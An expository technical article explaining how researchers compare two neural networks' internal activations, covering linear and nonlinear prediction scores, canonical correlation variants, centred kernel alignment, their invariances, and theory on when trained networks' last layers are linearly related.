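# Linear and nonlinear predictability of one neural network's activations from another's as a measure of representational alignment

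## What it means to predict one network's activations from another's

Two neural networks trained separately on the same task usually have different activations, the numbers they compute internally for each input, even when they give the same answers. One way to compare the networks is to try to predict one's activations from the other's. If weighted sums are enough, the networks are closely aligned, meaning they hold much the same information in much the same form. If the prediction needs a nonlinear function, the relation is looser, and it is less clear what a successful prediction shows. Researchers make these comparisons to find out whether networks with different starting weights, designs or training data represent their inputs similarly, and whether a finding about one network holds for another.

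### Two matrices from the same inputs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and constants.

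To compare network A with network B, researchers run both on the same $n$ inputs, say 10,000 photographs, and record the activations of one layer in each. The activations form two matrices, $X$ for A and $Y$ for B. Each row corresponds to an input and each column to a unit, which is the convention in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). The matrices may have different numbers of columns, but row 7 of $X$ and row 7 of $Y$ must come from the same photograph. This matching of rows is the only correspondence between the two matrices. Most methods then centre the columns by subtracting each unit's average over the inputs.

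### Why the units need not match

Comparing $X$ and $Y$ column by column rarely makes sense, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. In a toy example from *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2019), shuffling the units of one layer of a trained network and undoing the shuffle in the next layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

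Suppose three units have the values 2, 0 and 5, and a unit in the next layer gives them the weights 1, 4 and −1. Its weighted sum is 2 + 0 − 5 = −3. Reordering the units to 5, 2, 0 and the weights to −1, 1, 4 leaves the sum at −3. In general, if reordering turns the activations $x$ into $Px$, replacing the next layer's weights $W$ with $WP^{-1}$ leaves $Wx$ unchanged. A unit-by-unit comparison would show little similarity between the original and reordered networks, even though they compute the same thing. Liang and colleagues describe this as a difference between a layer's "features", its explicit output, and its "knowledge", the set of visual concepts that the output encodes.

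Shuffling is a mild case of an invertible linear change, and the next layer can undo any such change in the same way, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The change may make every unit a blend of all the old ones, so that no unit in one network has a counterpart in the other, without changing the network's output. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) distinguishes strong alignment, where individual units match after reordering and rescaling, from weak alignment, where the representations agree only up to a linear map plus a constant. Linear prediction tests for weak alignment.

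Whether two linearly related layers should count as "the same" is partly a matter of choice. Kornblith and colleagues are reluctant to always treat them as the same. The next layer could undo an invertible linear change, but the change still affects training, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most. Networks trained from different random starting weights also tend to share these high-variance directions, and a score that ignores all invertible linear changes doesn't measure that agreement.

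### Source, target and the score

Prediction has a direction. The source is the network whose activations go into the calculation, and the target is the network whose activations should come out. A linear map computes each target unit as a weighted sum of source units, usually plus a constant. With A as the source, the prediction is $XB$, where the matrix $B$ holds one column of weights for each target unit. Fitting the map means choosing the weights that make the squared errors smallest. The usual score is the share of the target's variance that the map explains:

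$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert Y - XB \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

Here $Y$ has centred columns and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The residual $Y - XB$ is the part of the target that the map fails to reconstruct. R² is 1 when the reconstruction is exact and 0 when the map does no better than always guessing each unit's average. The shuffled layer scores 1 in both directions because $B$ can put the units back in order.

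A nonlinear map has one or more nonlinear layers between the source and target. Each layer applies a linear map, then a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each unit. The score is computed the same way, with the new prediction in place of $XB$.

A score on the inputs used for fitting can be worthless. If the source layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a linear map can generally reproduce any target, even random numbers, because it has at least as many weights for each target unit as values to match. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than their training sets have examples, so this can happen in practice. Fitting on some inputs and computing R² on others avoids this problem.

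On those held-out inputs, R² can fall below zero, meaning the map predicts worse than guessing the average. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted linear maps between 20 pairs of language models on 70% of 817 questions and scored them on the rest. For layers three-quarters of the way through each model, the average R² was 0.34. When they shuffled the target's rows, so that the source activations for each question were paired with the target activations for a different one, the average was −0.27. A map fitted to mismatched rows learns noise, which adds error to its predictions on new questions.

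An R² describes two networks only on a particular range of inputs, so a report of held-out R² also has to specify which inputs were held out. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, covered all 110 ordered pairs of 11 language models and nine domains of questions. Maps fitted on one domain averaged an R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. The earlier paper reported a similar collapse between verbal and arithmetic questions and presented it as evidence that the two kinds of reasoning occupy separate parts of the activation space. The follow-up offers the simpler explanation that the maps were extrapolating. Maps fitted on all nine domains averaged 0.47, almost as high as the single-domain maps on their own domains, so a single linear relation does cover all nine, but data from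 one domain aren't enough to identify it.

### Why A can predict B when B does not predict A

Klabunde and colleagues class the regression score as asymmetric, and its values in the two directions can differ greatly. In a small example, one layer has two units with the values $(x, 0)$ and the other has two units with the values $(x, M(x^2-1))$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution and $M$ is a constant.

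A linear map predicts $(x, 0)$ from the other layer with an R² of 1 by copying $x$ and ignoring the other unit. In the opposite direction, the map still predicts $x$ exactly, but $x^2$ is uncorrelated with $x$, so the best linear prediction of the second unit is its average, zero. The map explains 1 of the target's total variance of $1 + 2M^2$, so R² is $1/(1+2M^2)$. This is 0.11 when $M = 2$ and approaches zero as $M$ grows. A map that could square $x$ would have an R² of 1, because $x$ determines both target units.

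A low score can also mean that the source network lacks information needed to predict the target's activations. Liang and colleagues trained one image classifier to tell apart 320 species of birds and dogs, and another with the same design only to tell birds from dogs. The 320-species network reconstructed more of the bird-or-dog network's activations than the bird-or-dog network did of its activations, a result they show with pictures of the activations rather than a measured share of variance. A network that only has to separate birds from dogs can discard most of what distinguishes one warbler from another, and no map from a layer can recover what that layer has discarded, however many nonlinear layers the map has.

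R² weights each part of the target by how much it varies, so a feature that two networks share can count heavily when one network is the target and little when the other is. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, analyze this effect for a layer whose activations are a linear function of a few quantities $z$ plus a remainder uncorrelated with $z$. The R² for predicting the layer from $z$ equals the share of the layer's variance that comes from the linear part. That share can be tiny even when a linear map recovers $z$ from the layer almost perfectly.

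Prediction between image networks and monkey brains can be strongly asymmetric. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, found that prediction from one monkey's neurons to another's was symmetric. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units much less well, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) found that recordings from monkey visual cortex explained 12% of the variance in one image network's units. They then retrained the network with a penalty that changes how its variance spreads across directions in activation space. The recordings explained 29% in the retrained networks whose variance was most concentrated in a few directions, though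 these networks predicted the neurons slightly less well. Retraining may have changed other things too, but the result fits the algebra. Some of the asymmetry probably comes from how the target's variance is spread, and not only from what the two systems have in common.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the literature switches between three questions without clearly marking the change. One is whether a labelled property, such as the presence of a dog in a photograph, can be read from a network's activations. Researchers answer it by training a probe, a small model that predicts the label from the activations, which requires one network and a set of labels.

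Another question is whether two networks share a geometry, meaning that inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. Similarity indices such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure this by comparing the similarities among inputs in one network with those in the other. CKA does not require fitting a map between the networks, and it gives the same value in both directions.

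Prediction tests whether one network's activations can be computed from the other's. The test requires no labels, and its result depends on which network is used to predict the other and on the kind of map allowed, such as linear or nonlinear.

These measures can give different answers about the same network. Kutluozen and colleagues simulated a network with random, untrained weights whose inputs depended on two hidden coordinates. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly, but the coordinates explained only about 20% of the variance in the activations of wide versions of the network. In a trained version with a penalty on large weights, they explained nearly all of it, a difference that the probe's accuracy did not reveal. The measures disagreed less for the 11 language models in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. Their average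 CKA at middle depth was high, at 0.84, while linear maps fitted and tested within a domain explained about half the variance.

Perfect linear prediction guarantees that everything linearly readable in the target is also linearly readable in the source. If $Y = XB$ exactly, then a linear probe with weights $w$ on the target gives $Yw = X(Bw)$, which is a linear probe on the source. The guarantee doesn't hold when prediction is imperfect, because even at an R² of 0.95, the property of interest may be in the 5% of variance that the prediction doesn't explain.

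### Why it matters for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its activations. In a language model, they might find a refusal direction, a pattern across the units of a layer that makes the model decline requests when they add it to the activations. That direction is specific to one model, but if a linear map predicts a second model's activations from the first's, researchers might be able to use the map to find the corresponding direction in the second model without a new search.

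Armstrong and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of models. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the carried direction had on average 54% of the effect of the direction found in the target itself. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised the average to 102%. Random directions had at most 1% of the effect. They did not test circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a computation together) or the features that sparse autoencoders extract. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large dictionary.

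A feature may exist in a second model and still not be usable there. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary of features for four language models. For 88 of the 90 features examined, the same label fitted all four models. But features that detect particular tokens, the word fragments these models read, never steered a model's behaviour, and the effects of features were far from perfectly consistent across models. A map's R² doesn't reliably indicate its usefulness either. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong and colleagues replaced one model's activations with activations mapped from another to correct the first model's wrong answers. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) between a map's R² and how often the replacement worked.

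Predictability is easiest to interpret when the map is linear. If a linear map from A to B fails but a map with two nonlinear layers succeeds, A may hold B's information in another form, as with $x$ and $x^2$ above, or the map may itself be computing B's features. For example, a nonlinear map can perfectly predict any layer of B from an image's raw pixels, because the layers of B up to that one are such a map, but nobody would conclude that the pixels and B share a representation.

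Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee kept their maps linear because a sufficiently expressive function could make representations appear aligned when they are not. Liang and colleagues allowed nonlinear layers and used the number of them to measure how difficult the prediction is, though they called this number "just a rough approximation". What does it show about two networks when a linear map between them fails and a nonlinear one succeeds?

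## How regression, canonical correlation and centred kernel alignment score a linear relation

How strong a linear relation between two networks looks depends on the score. Two layers can predict each other with an R² of 1 in both directions and still have a centred kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.02. A third common score, a summary of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), can disagree with both. Kornblith and colleagues found that the scores differ because they add up the same quantities with different weights.

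### The three formulas

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations of the source and the target on the same $n$ inputs, and let $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Assume for now that each layer has fewer units than there are inputs, and that no unit is a weighted sum of the others.

For regression, think of each unit as a list of $n$ numbers, which is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The weighted sums of source units fill a flat subspace of that space, and the best prediction of a target unit is the nearest point in the subspace. Let $Q_X$ be a matrix whose columns span the same subspace as the columns of $X$ but have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The best prediction of $Y$ is then $Q_XQ_X^{\mathsf T}Y$. The residual is perpendicular to the prediction, so by Pythagoras their squared sizes add up to $\lVert Y\rVert^2$,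 and the definition of R² becomes

$$R^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

CCA treats the two layers alike. It finds one weighted sum of source units and one weighted sum of target units whose values correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. That correlation is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. CCA then finds the next most correlated pair among the sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, and continues for $p$ pairs, where $p$ is the number of units in the narrower layer. The correlations turn out to be the singular values of $Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y$, where $Q_Y$ is the same kind of matrix for the target. Their mean square is therefore

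$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y\rVert^2}{p}.$$

This is the regression formula with $Q_Y$ in place of $Y$. The substitution whitens the target, which means it re-expresses the target in uncorrelated directions and rescales them to have equal variance. When the target is no wider than the source, the CCA score is the R² for predicting the whitened target.

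CKA starts from the matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$, which has a row and a column for every input. Each entry is the dot product of the source's activations on two inputs. The entry is large and positive when the two inputs push the layer away from its average in the same direction. $YY^{\mathsf T}$ does the same for the target. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables of similarities, with each table read as one long list of numbers:

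$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables, which equals $\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert^2$. Up to a constant, this is also the sum of the squared covariances between every source unit and every target unit, so comparing inputs and comparing units give the same number. Statisticians have long known the normalized version as the RV coefficient.

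### One set of overlaps, three weightings

The singular value decomposition puts the scores in a common form. It re-expresses each layer as a set of principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of units ordered by variance. Let $u_X^i$ be the values of the source's $i$-th component over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be the component's squared singular value, which is proportional to its variance. Define $u_Y^j$ and $\lambda_Y^j$ in the same way for the target. The overlap

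$$M_{ij} = \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2$$

is the squared correlation between component $i$ of the source and component $j$ of the target. In these terms,

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}}{p}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_Y^j M_{ij}}{\sum_j \lambda_Y^j},$$

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

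For a fixed target component $j$, the sum of $M_{ij}$ over $i$ is the share of that component's variance that the source explains. R² is the average of these shares, weighted by each component's variance in the target. CCA (again with the target no wider than the source) is the unweighted average, so a component that barely varies counts as much as the largest. CKA weights each overlap $M_{ij}$ by the variances of both the source and target components, so a shared direction raises CKA substantially only if it has high variance in both networks.

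Kornblith and colleagues also describe a continuous path between the three. An older variant of CCA, the canonical ridge, adds a penalty on large weights, with a strength $\kappa_X$ for the source and $\kappa_Y$ for the target. Each overlap then gets the weight

$$\frac{\lambda_X^i}{\lambda_X^i+\kappa_X}\cdot\frac{\lambda_Y^j}{\lambda_Y^j+\kappa_Y}.$$

When both penalties are zero, every weight is 1 and the result is CCA. If only the target's penalty grows without limit, the weights become proportional to $\lambda_Y^j$ and the result, suitably normalized, is regression. If both penalties grow without limit, the result is CKA. Kornblith and colleagues decided against intermediate penalties, partly because tuning the penalty makes it less clear what "similarity" means.

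### Two worked examples

Suppose layers $X$ and $Y$ each have two uncorrelated directions. In example (a), the layers share both directions, but the variances are 100 and 1 in $X$ and 1 and 100 in $Y$. In example (b), the variances are 100 and 1 in both layers, but the layers share only the first direction, and the second direction of each layer is uncorrelated with everything in the other. The last row of the table shows a version of example (b) in which the layers share only the direction with variance 1.

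| Pair | R² | CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) both directions shared, variances swapped | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| (b) only the strong direction shared | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| (b) changed: only the weak direction shared | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

In example (a), a linear map multiplies the first direction by 0.1 and the second by 10, and the reconstruction is exact. CKA is

$$\frac{100\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 100}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+100^2}} = \frac{200}{10001} \approx 0.02.$$

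If the larger variance is $V$ instead of 100, CKA is $2V/(V^2+1)$, which goes to zero as $V$ grows while the other two scores stay at 1.

The low CKA reflects a difference in which inputs lie close together in the two layers. Suppose the first direction separates dogs from cats and the second separates bright photographs from dark ones. Two dogs then lie close together in $X$ whatever the light, while two dark photographs lie close together in $Y$ whatever the animal. A linear probe could still recover both the animal and the brightness from either layer.

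The perfect R² in example (a) is also fragile. Adding random noise of variance 1 to the second direction of $X$ raises the layer's total variance only from 101 to 102, but it lowers R² from 1 to 0.50. This is because the source now explains only half the variance of the target's second component, which accounts for nearly all of the target's variance. The CCA score falls to 0.75. CKA hardly changes because it gives that direction of $X$ little weight.

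Example (a) also limits the conclusion that the choice of metric matters little for sufficiently hard tasks. *Contravariance Theory* reaches this conclusion by arguing that linear agreement then forces strong alignment, meaning that individual units match up to reordering and rescaling. If the two directions in example (a) are single units in ReLU networks, the layers match in this way but still have a CKA of 0.02.

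In example (b), R² is $100/101$ and CKA is $100^2/(100^2+1^2)$. CKA is higher because it squares the variances, which gives the strong direction even more weight. The CCA score is 0.5 because half the directions have no counterpart. This score badly understates the agreement if the weak direction is noise, but if that direction carries the property a researcher cares about, the CKA of 0.9999 hides the fact that the other network lacks it.

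The bottom row shows a problem with CCA, which gives the same score, 0.5, to a pair of networks that agree on 99% of their variance and a pair that agree on 1% of it.

### Two repairs to canonical correlation

CCA's equal weighting was a known problem before CKA was applied to neural networks. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compares a layer $A$ of 50 dimensions with two layers of 200 dimensions, $B$ and $C$, that both contain $A$'s 50 dimensions. The other 150 dimensions are noise in $B$ and useful features in $C$. Both comparisons give the same canonical correlations, 50 ones and otherwise zeros, although $A$ captures all the useful features in $B$ and only some of those in $C$.

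Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), keeps only the highest-variance components of each layer, enough to explain 99% of its variance, before running CCA. It then averages the canonical correlations $\rho_i$ without squaring them. Most directions in a trained layer are probably dispensable. When Raghu and colleagues kept only the 25 best-aligned SVCCA directions of a 512-unit layer in an image classifier, accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining.

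A hard cut-off is also a problem, because dropping a weak direction can change the score sharply. In both examples, the strong direction has 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA keeps it and drops the other. In example (a), the direction kept in $X$ is uncorrelated with the one kept in $Y$, so the score falls from 1 to 0. In example (b), the score rises from 0.5 to 1. The result also depends on which version of the rule is used. The 99% threshold applies to variance in the main text of *SVCCA*, but to the sum of the singular values in the appendix. The singular values here are 10 and 1, so the strong direction is only 91% of their sum. Under the appendix's rule, SVCCA therefore keeps both directions and gives the same values as plain CCA.

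Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut-off with gradual weights. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end of it, and found that many canonical correlations kept changing well after the network's performance had settled. The directions that stabilized early stayed stable, while the others kept drifting, which suggests that the drifting ones don't matter much to the task. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) therefore weights each canonical correlation by how much of one layer's activity its direction accounts for:

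$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle|.$$

Here $h_i$ holds the values of the layer's $i$-th canonical direction over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and $z_j$ holds the activations of its $j$-th unit. In example (b) the weights are 10 and 1, so PWCCA is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Morcos and colleagues tested the idea on artificial pairs of layers with a known mixture of shared signal and unshared noise. As the share of noise dimensions grew, the plain average increasingly underestimated the common structure, while PWCCA stayed nearly constant and SVCCA fell in between. They also trained five image classifiers on correct labels and five on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. PWCCA showed that, in later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to each other than the memorizing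 networks were, and that their similarity rose further in the last two layers. Plain CCA showed the same broad pattern but did not show this further rise.

PWCCA is very close to linear regression. Kornblith and colleagues proved that squaring both the correlations and the dot products in its formula gives the R² for predicting the weighted layer from the other one, provided the weighted layer is no wider. This explains why PWCCA, like R², is asymmetric, and leaves little reason to prefer it to ordinary regression.

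Low-variance directions are also the hardest to estimate. This matters most for comparisons with brains, where researchers record only a small sample of the neurons. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) showed that with few neurons, the estimated components point in different directions from the true ones, which reduces the overlaps and makes both CCA and CKA underestimate similarity. Only the largest components remain reliable, so a score that weights all directions equally relies mostly on unreliable ones.

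### What each score is invariant to

A score is invariant to a transformation of a layer's activations if the transformation doesn't change the score. Three kinds of transformation matter here. An invertible linear map can mix and stretch directions in any way that another linear map can undo. An orthogonal map, such as a reordering of the units, only rotates or reflects the activations, so it preserves all distances between inputs. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. Adding a constant to a unit's activations doesn't change any of the scores, because centring removes it.

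| Score | Any invertible linear map | Orthogonal map | Uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | source only | yes | yes |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | only if the kept subspace stays the same | yes | yes |
| PWCCA | only for the layer without weights | only for the layer without weights | yes |
| Linear CKA | no | yes | yes |
| RBF CKA | no | yes | if the bandwidth scales too |

Kornblith and colleagues note that the regression score is invariant to invertible linear transformations of the source layer but not of the target layer. Other papers don't make this distinction. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) calls regression invariant to these transformations, while the survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists it as not invariant. In the formula, $Q_X^{\mathsf T}Y$ depends on the source only through the subspace that its units span, which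 no invertible linear map changes. Stretching the target, however, changes the variances used as weights. In example (b), multiplying the target's second direction by 10 gives both directions a variance of 100, and R² falls from 0.99 to 0.5.

Unlike CKA, the related orthogonal Procrustes method fits a map, by finding the rotation or reflection of $X$ that comes closest to $Y$. If the map may also scale everything by one common factor, its best R² in example (a) is 400/10201, about 0.04, compared with 1 for an unrestricted linear map. So a low CKA alongside a high R² can mean that the prediction works only by stretching some directions much more than others.

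*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) generalizes this reading by matching each similarity score to its own family of allowed maps. It measures how much one network's activations reveal about another's when the map between them is limited to rotation and uniform scaling. In simple fully connected networks, CKA accounted for 94% of the variation in this measure. SVCCA accounted for only 65%, probably because its cut-off discards information spread over many weak directions.

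### Why full invariance fails in wide layers

Kornblith and colleagues give a theorem showing that a score invariant to every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many units as there are inputs.

To prove this, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the activations of two layers with $p$ units each, recorded on $n$ inputs, with $p \ge n$. Suppose the $n$ rows of each matrix are linearly independent, meaning that no input's activations are a weighted sum of the activations on other inputs. This is normally true with that many units. We can then add $p - n$ rows below those of $X_1$ so that all $p$ rows of the enlarged matrix $X_1'$ are independent, and do the same for $X_2$. Both enlarged matrices are square and invertible, so $A = X_1'^{-1}X_2'$ is invertible too, and $X_1'A = X_2'$. The top $n$ rows of that equation are $X_1A = X_2$.

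An invertible linear map therefore turns one layer into the other. A score $s$ with the invariance has to satisfy $s(X_1, Z) = s(X_1A, Z) = s(X_2, Z)$ for every third layer $Z$. Choosing $Z = X_2$ shows how bad this is: $X_1$ is exactly as similar to $X_2$ as $X_2$ is to itself. Nothing in the proof required $X_1$ to come from a trained network, so a matrix of random numbers would do as well. (Centring lowers the threshold by one, because the rows of a centred matrix add up to zero and at most $n-1$ of them can be independent.)

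More inputs solve the problem in principle, but for the widest layers even the whole training set would be too few.

Testing a fitted map on held-out inputs helps regression, but the score is then no longer invariant to stretching the source. With so wide a source, infinitely many maps fit the training inputs perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest weights. That choice depends on how strongly the source varies in each direction, so stretching the source changes the held-out predictions.

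CKA remains well defined at any width, since an orthogonal map cannot turn every layer into every other. However, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA's value for unrelated representations rises with width.

### Should a score ignore linear changes?

The main argument for full linear invariance is that the next layer could undo any invertible linear change. Raghu and colleagues accordingly define a layer as the subspace that its units span, which also makes it possible to compare networks of different designs. Morcos and colleagues add empirical evidence that CCA shows correctly trained classifiers resembling each other more than memorizing ones do, while Euclidean and cosine distances between activations do not. Those distances change even when a layer merely rotates, so the result shows only that a score needs some invariance,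 and CKA's more limited invariance might have been enough.

Kornblith and colleagues argue against full invariance because the scale of a direction carries information. Distances between inputs in activation space depend mostly on the high-variance directions, and these distances are useful in practice, for example in transferring the style of one picture to another. Scale also affects training, but rotating a layer's activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged if the starting weights have no preferred direction.

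They also compared sublayers in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers alternate between attention sublayers, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward sublayers, which process each word separately. When activations were taken after a step that multiplies each unit by its own learned factor, CKA showed that sublayers of the same type resemble each other, consistently across separately trained networks. CCA could not show this because it is invariant to rescaling individual units.

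Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, describe the disagreement as a difference in penalties. They assign every input a random number as its label, fit a readout (a weighted sum of units) to those labels in each network, and measure how well the two readouts' outputs agree, averaged over many random labellings. If the fitting penalizes only large outputs, the normalized average is the mean squared CCA score (for layers of equal width). If it penalizes only large weights, the result is linear CKA. Penalizing both gives the distance in *GULP* (2022), which compares ridge regressions, meaning linear fits with a penalty on large weights.

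CCA is therefore the natural score if later layers can easily amplify a low-variance direction, and CKA is the natural score if amplification is hard. Real networks are probably somewhere in between. They can learn large weights, but gradient descent is slow to find them, and many training procedures penalize them. If the question is only whether a linear map can compute $Y$ from $X$, the score should be invariant to invertible linear transformations of $X$, because the map can have any weights. The researcher must still choose how to weight the directions of $Y$, since the two networks don't determine this.

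Measures that are also invariant to nonlinear transformations are even worse at distinguishing layers. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, does not change under any invertible transformation. Kornblith and colleagues point out that in a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, the total information in it, so all layers count as equally similar to each other. Measuring similarity with a nonlinear map of unlimited capacity has the same defect, as the earlier example of raw pixels illustrates.

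### Kernel CKA is nonlinear but fits no map

CKA also comes in a nonlinear form. In place of dot products, it uses a kernel, a function that turns the activations on two inputs into a similarity. The usual one is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. If $K$ and $L$ are the tables of similarities for the two networks, and $H$ is the matrix that centres them, then

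$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KHKH)\,\operatorname{tr}(LHLH)}},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is again the cosine between two tables. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that uniform scaling has no effect, and found that the RBF and linear versions gave similar results in most of their experiments.

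When the bandwidth $\sigma$ is very large, the RBF kernel is close to $1 - \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. Centring removes everything in that expression except a multiple of the dot product, so the score approaches linear CKA. When $\sigma$ is very small, each input is similar only to itself, as long as no two inputs produce the same activations. Both kernel matrices then approach the identity matrix, and the score approaches 1 whatever the two networks are. A high RBF CKA at a small bandwidth therefore may not show that the networks are similar.

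At moderate bandwidths, RBF CKA can detect relations that the linear scores do not. If the source's only unit is $x$ and the target's only unit is $x^2 - 1$, as defined in the earlier example, the two are uncorrelated, so R², CCA and linear CKA all approach zero as the number of inputs grows. RBF CKA stays above zero because its numerator approaches zero only if the two quantities are statistically independent.

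RBF CKA is still a poor substitute for a nonlinear prediction. A network with one hidden ReLU layer can approximate $x^2 - 1$ from $x$ arbitrarily closely over any bounded range, but no function recovers $x$ from $x^2 - 1$, because the sign is lost and the best guess is always zero. RBF CKA gives one score for both directions, so it cannot show this asymmetry. It uses a nonlinear measure of similarity within each network but fits no map between them, so there is no reconstruction, residual or number of layers to report.

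## Theory on when two trained networks should be linearly related

Training adjusts a network to improve its outputs without comparing its hidden layers to another network's, so a linear relation between the hidden layers of two separately trained networks needs an explanation. The simplest explanation starts at the output, because most networks compute the score for each label as a linear function of the final hidden layer.

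### Equal outputs and the last hidden layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that two networks with the same outputs must, under certain conditions, have linearly related last hidden layers. Their result covers networks that compute the probability of a label $y$ for an input $x$ as

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\mathsf T} g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\mathsf T} g(y')\big)}.$$

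Here $f(x)$ is the vector of $M$ activations in the last hidden layer, and $g(y)$ is the vector of $M$ weights for the label $y$. The dot products $f(x)^{\mathsf T}g(y)$ are the network's logits. Most image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, where $x$ is the text so far and the labels are the possible next tokens.

Suppose a second network, with activations $f'$ and weights $g'$, gives every label the same probability as the first on every input. For any two labels $a$ and $b$, the ratio $p(a\mid x)/p(b\mid x)$ is then the same in both networks. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

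$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^{\mathsf T} f(x) = \big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)^{\mathsf T} f'(x).$$

Now take $M$ pairs of labels. Let the columns of $L$ be the differences $g(a)-g(b)$ for these pairs, and let $L'$ hold the same differences for the second network. The $M$ equations become $L^{\mathsf T}f(x) = L'^{\mathsf T}f'(x)$, so if both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x) = (L'^{\mathsf T})^{-1}L^{\mathsf T} f(x).$$

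Neither matrix depends on $x$, so one invertible linear map works for every input.

For example, take two networks with two units each and three labels, $a$, $b$ and $c$. On some photograph, both networks give $a$ a log-probability 2 above that of $c$, and $b$ a log-probability 1 below that of $c$. If the first network's weight differences are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, its activations must be $(2,-1)$. If the second network's are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, its activations must be $(0.5, 1.5)$. On every photograph, the second network's first activation is half the sum of the first network's two activations, and its second activation is half their difference.

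The proof places no restriction on how the networks compute $f$. Each last layer is a linear function of the same log-probabilities, so the two layers are linear functions of each other, regardless of what the earlier layers compute.

The condition that $L$ and $L'$ are invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call diversity, requires at least $M+1$ labels. Language models easily meet this requirement. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 units in its last hidden layer. A classifier with 10 classes and 512 units in that layer has too few labels, so its probabilities determine the activations along only nine directions and leave the other 503 unconstrained.

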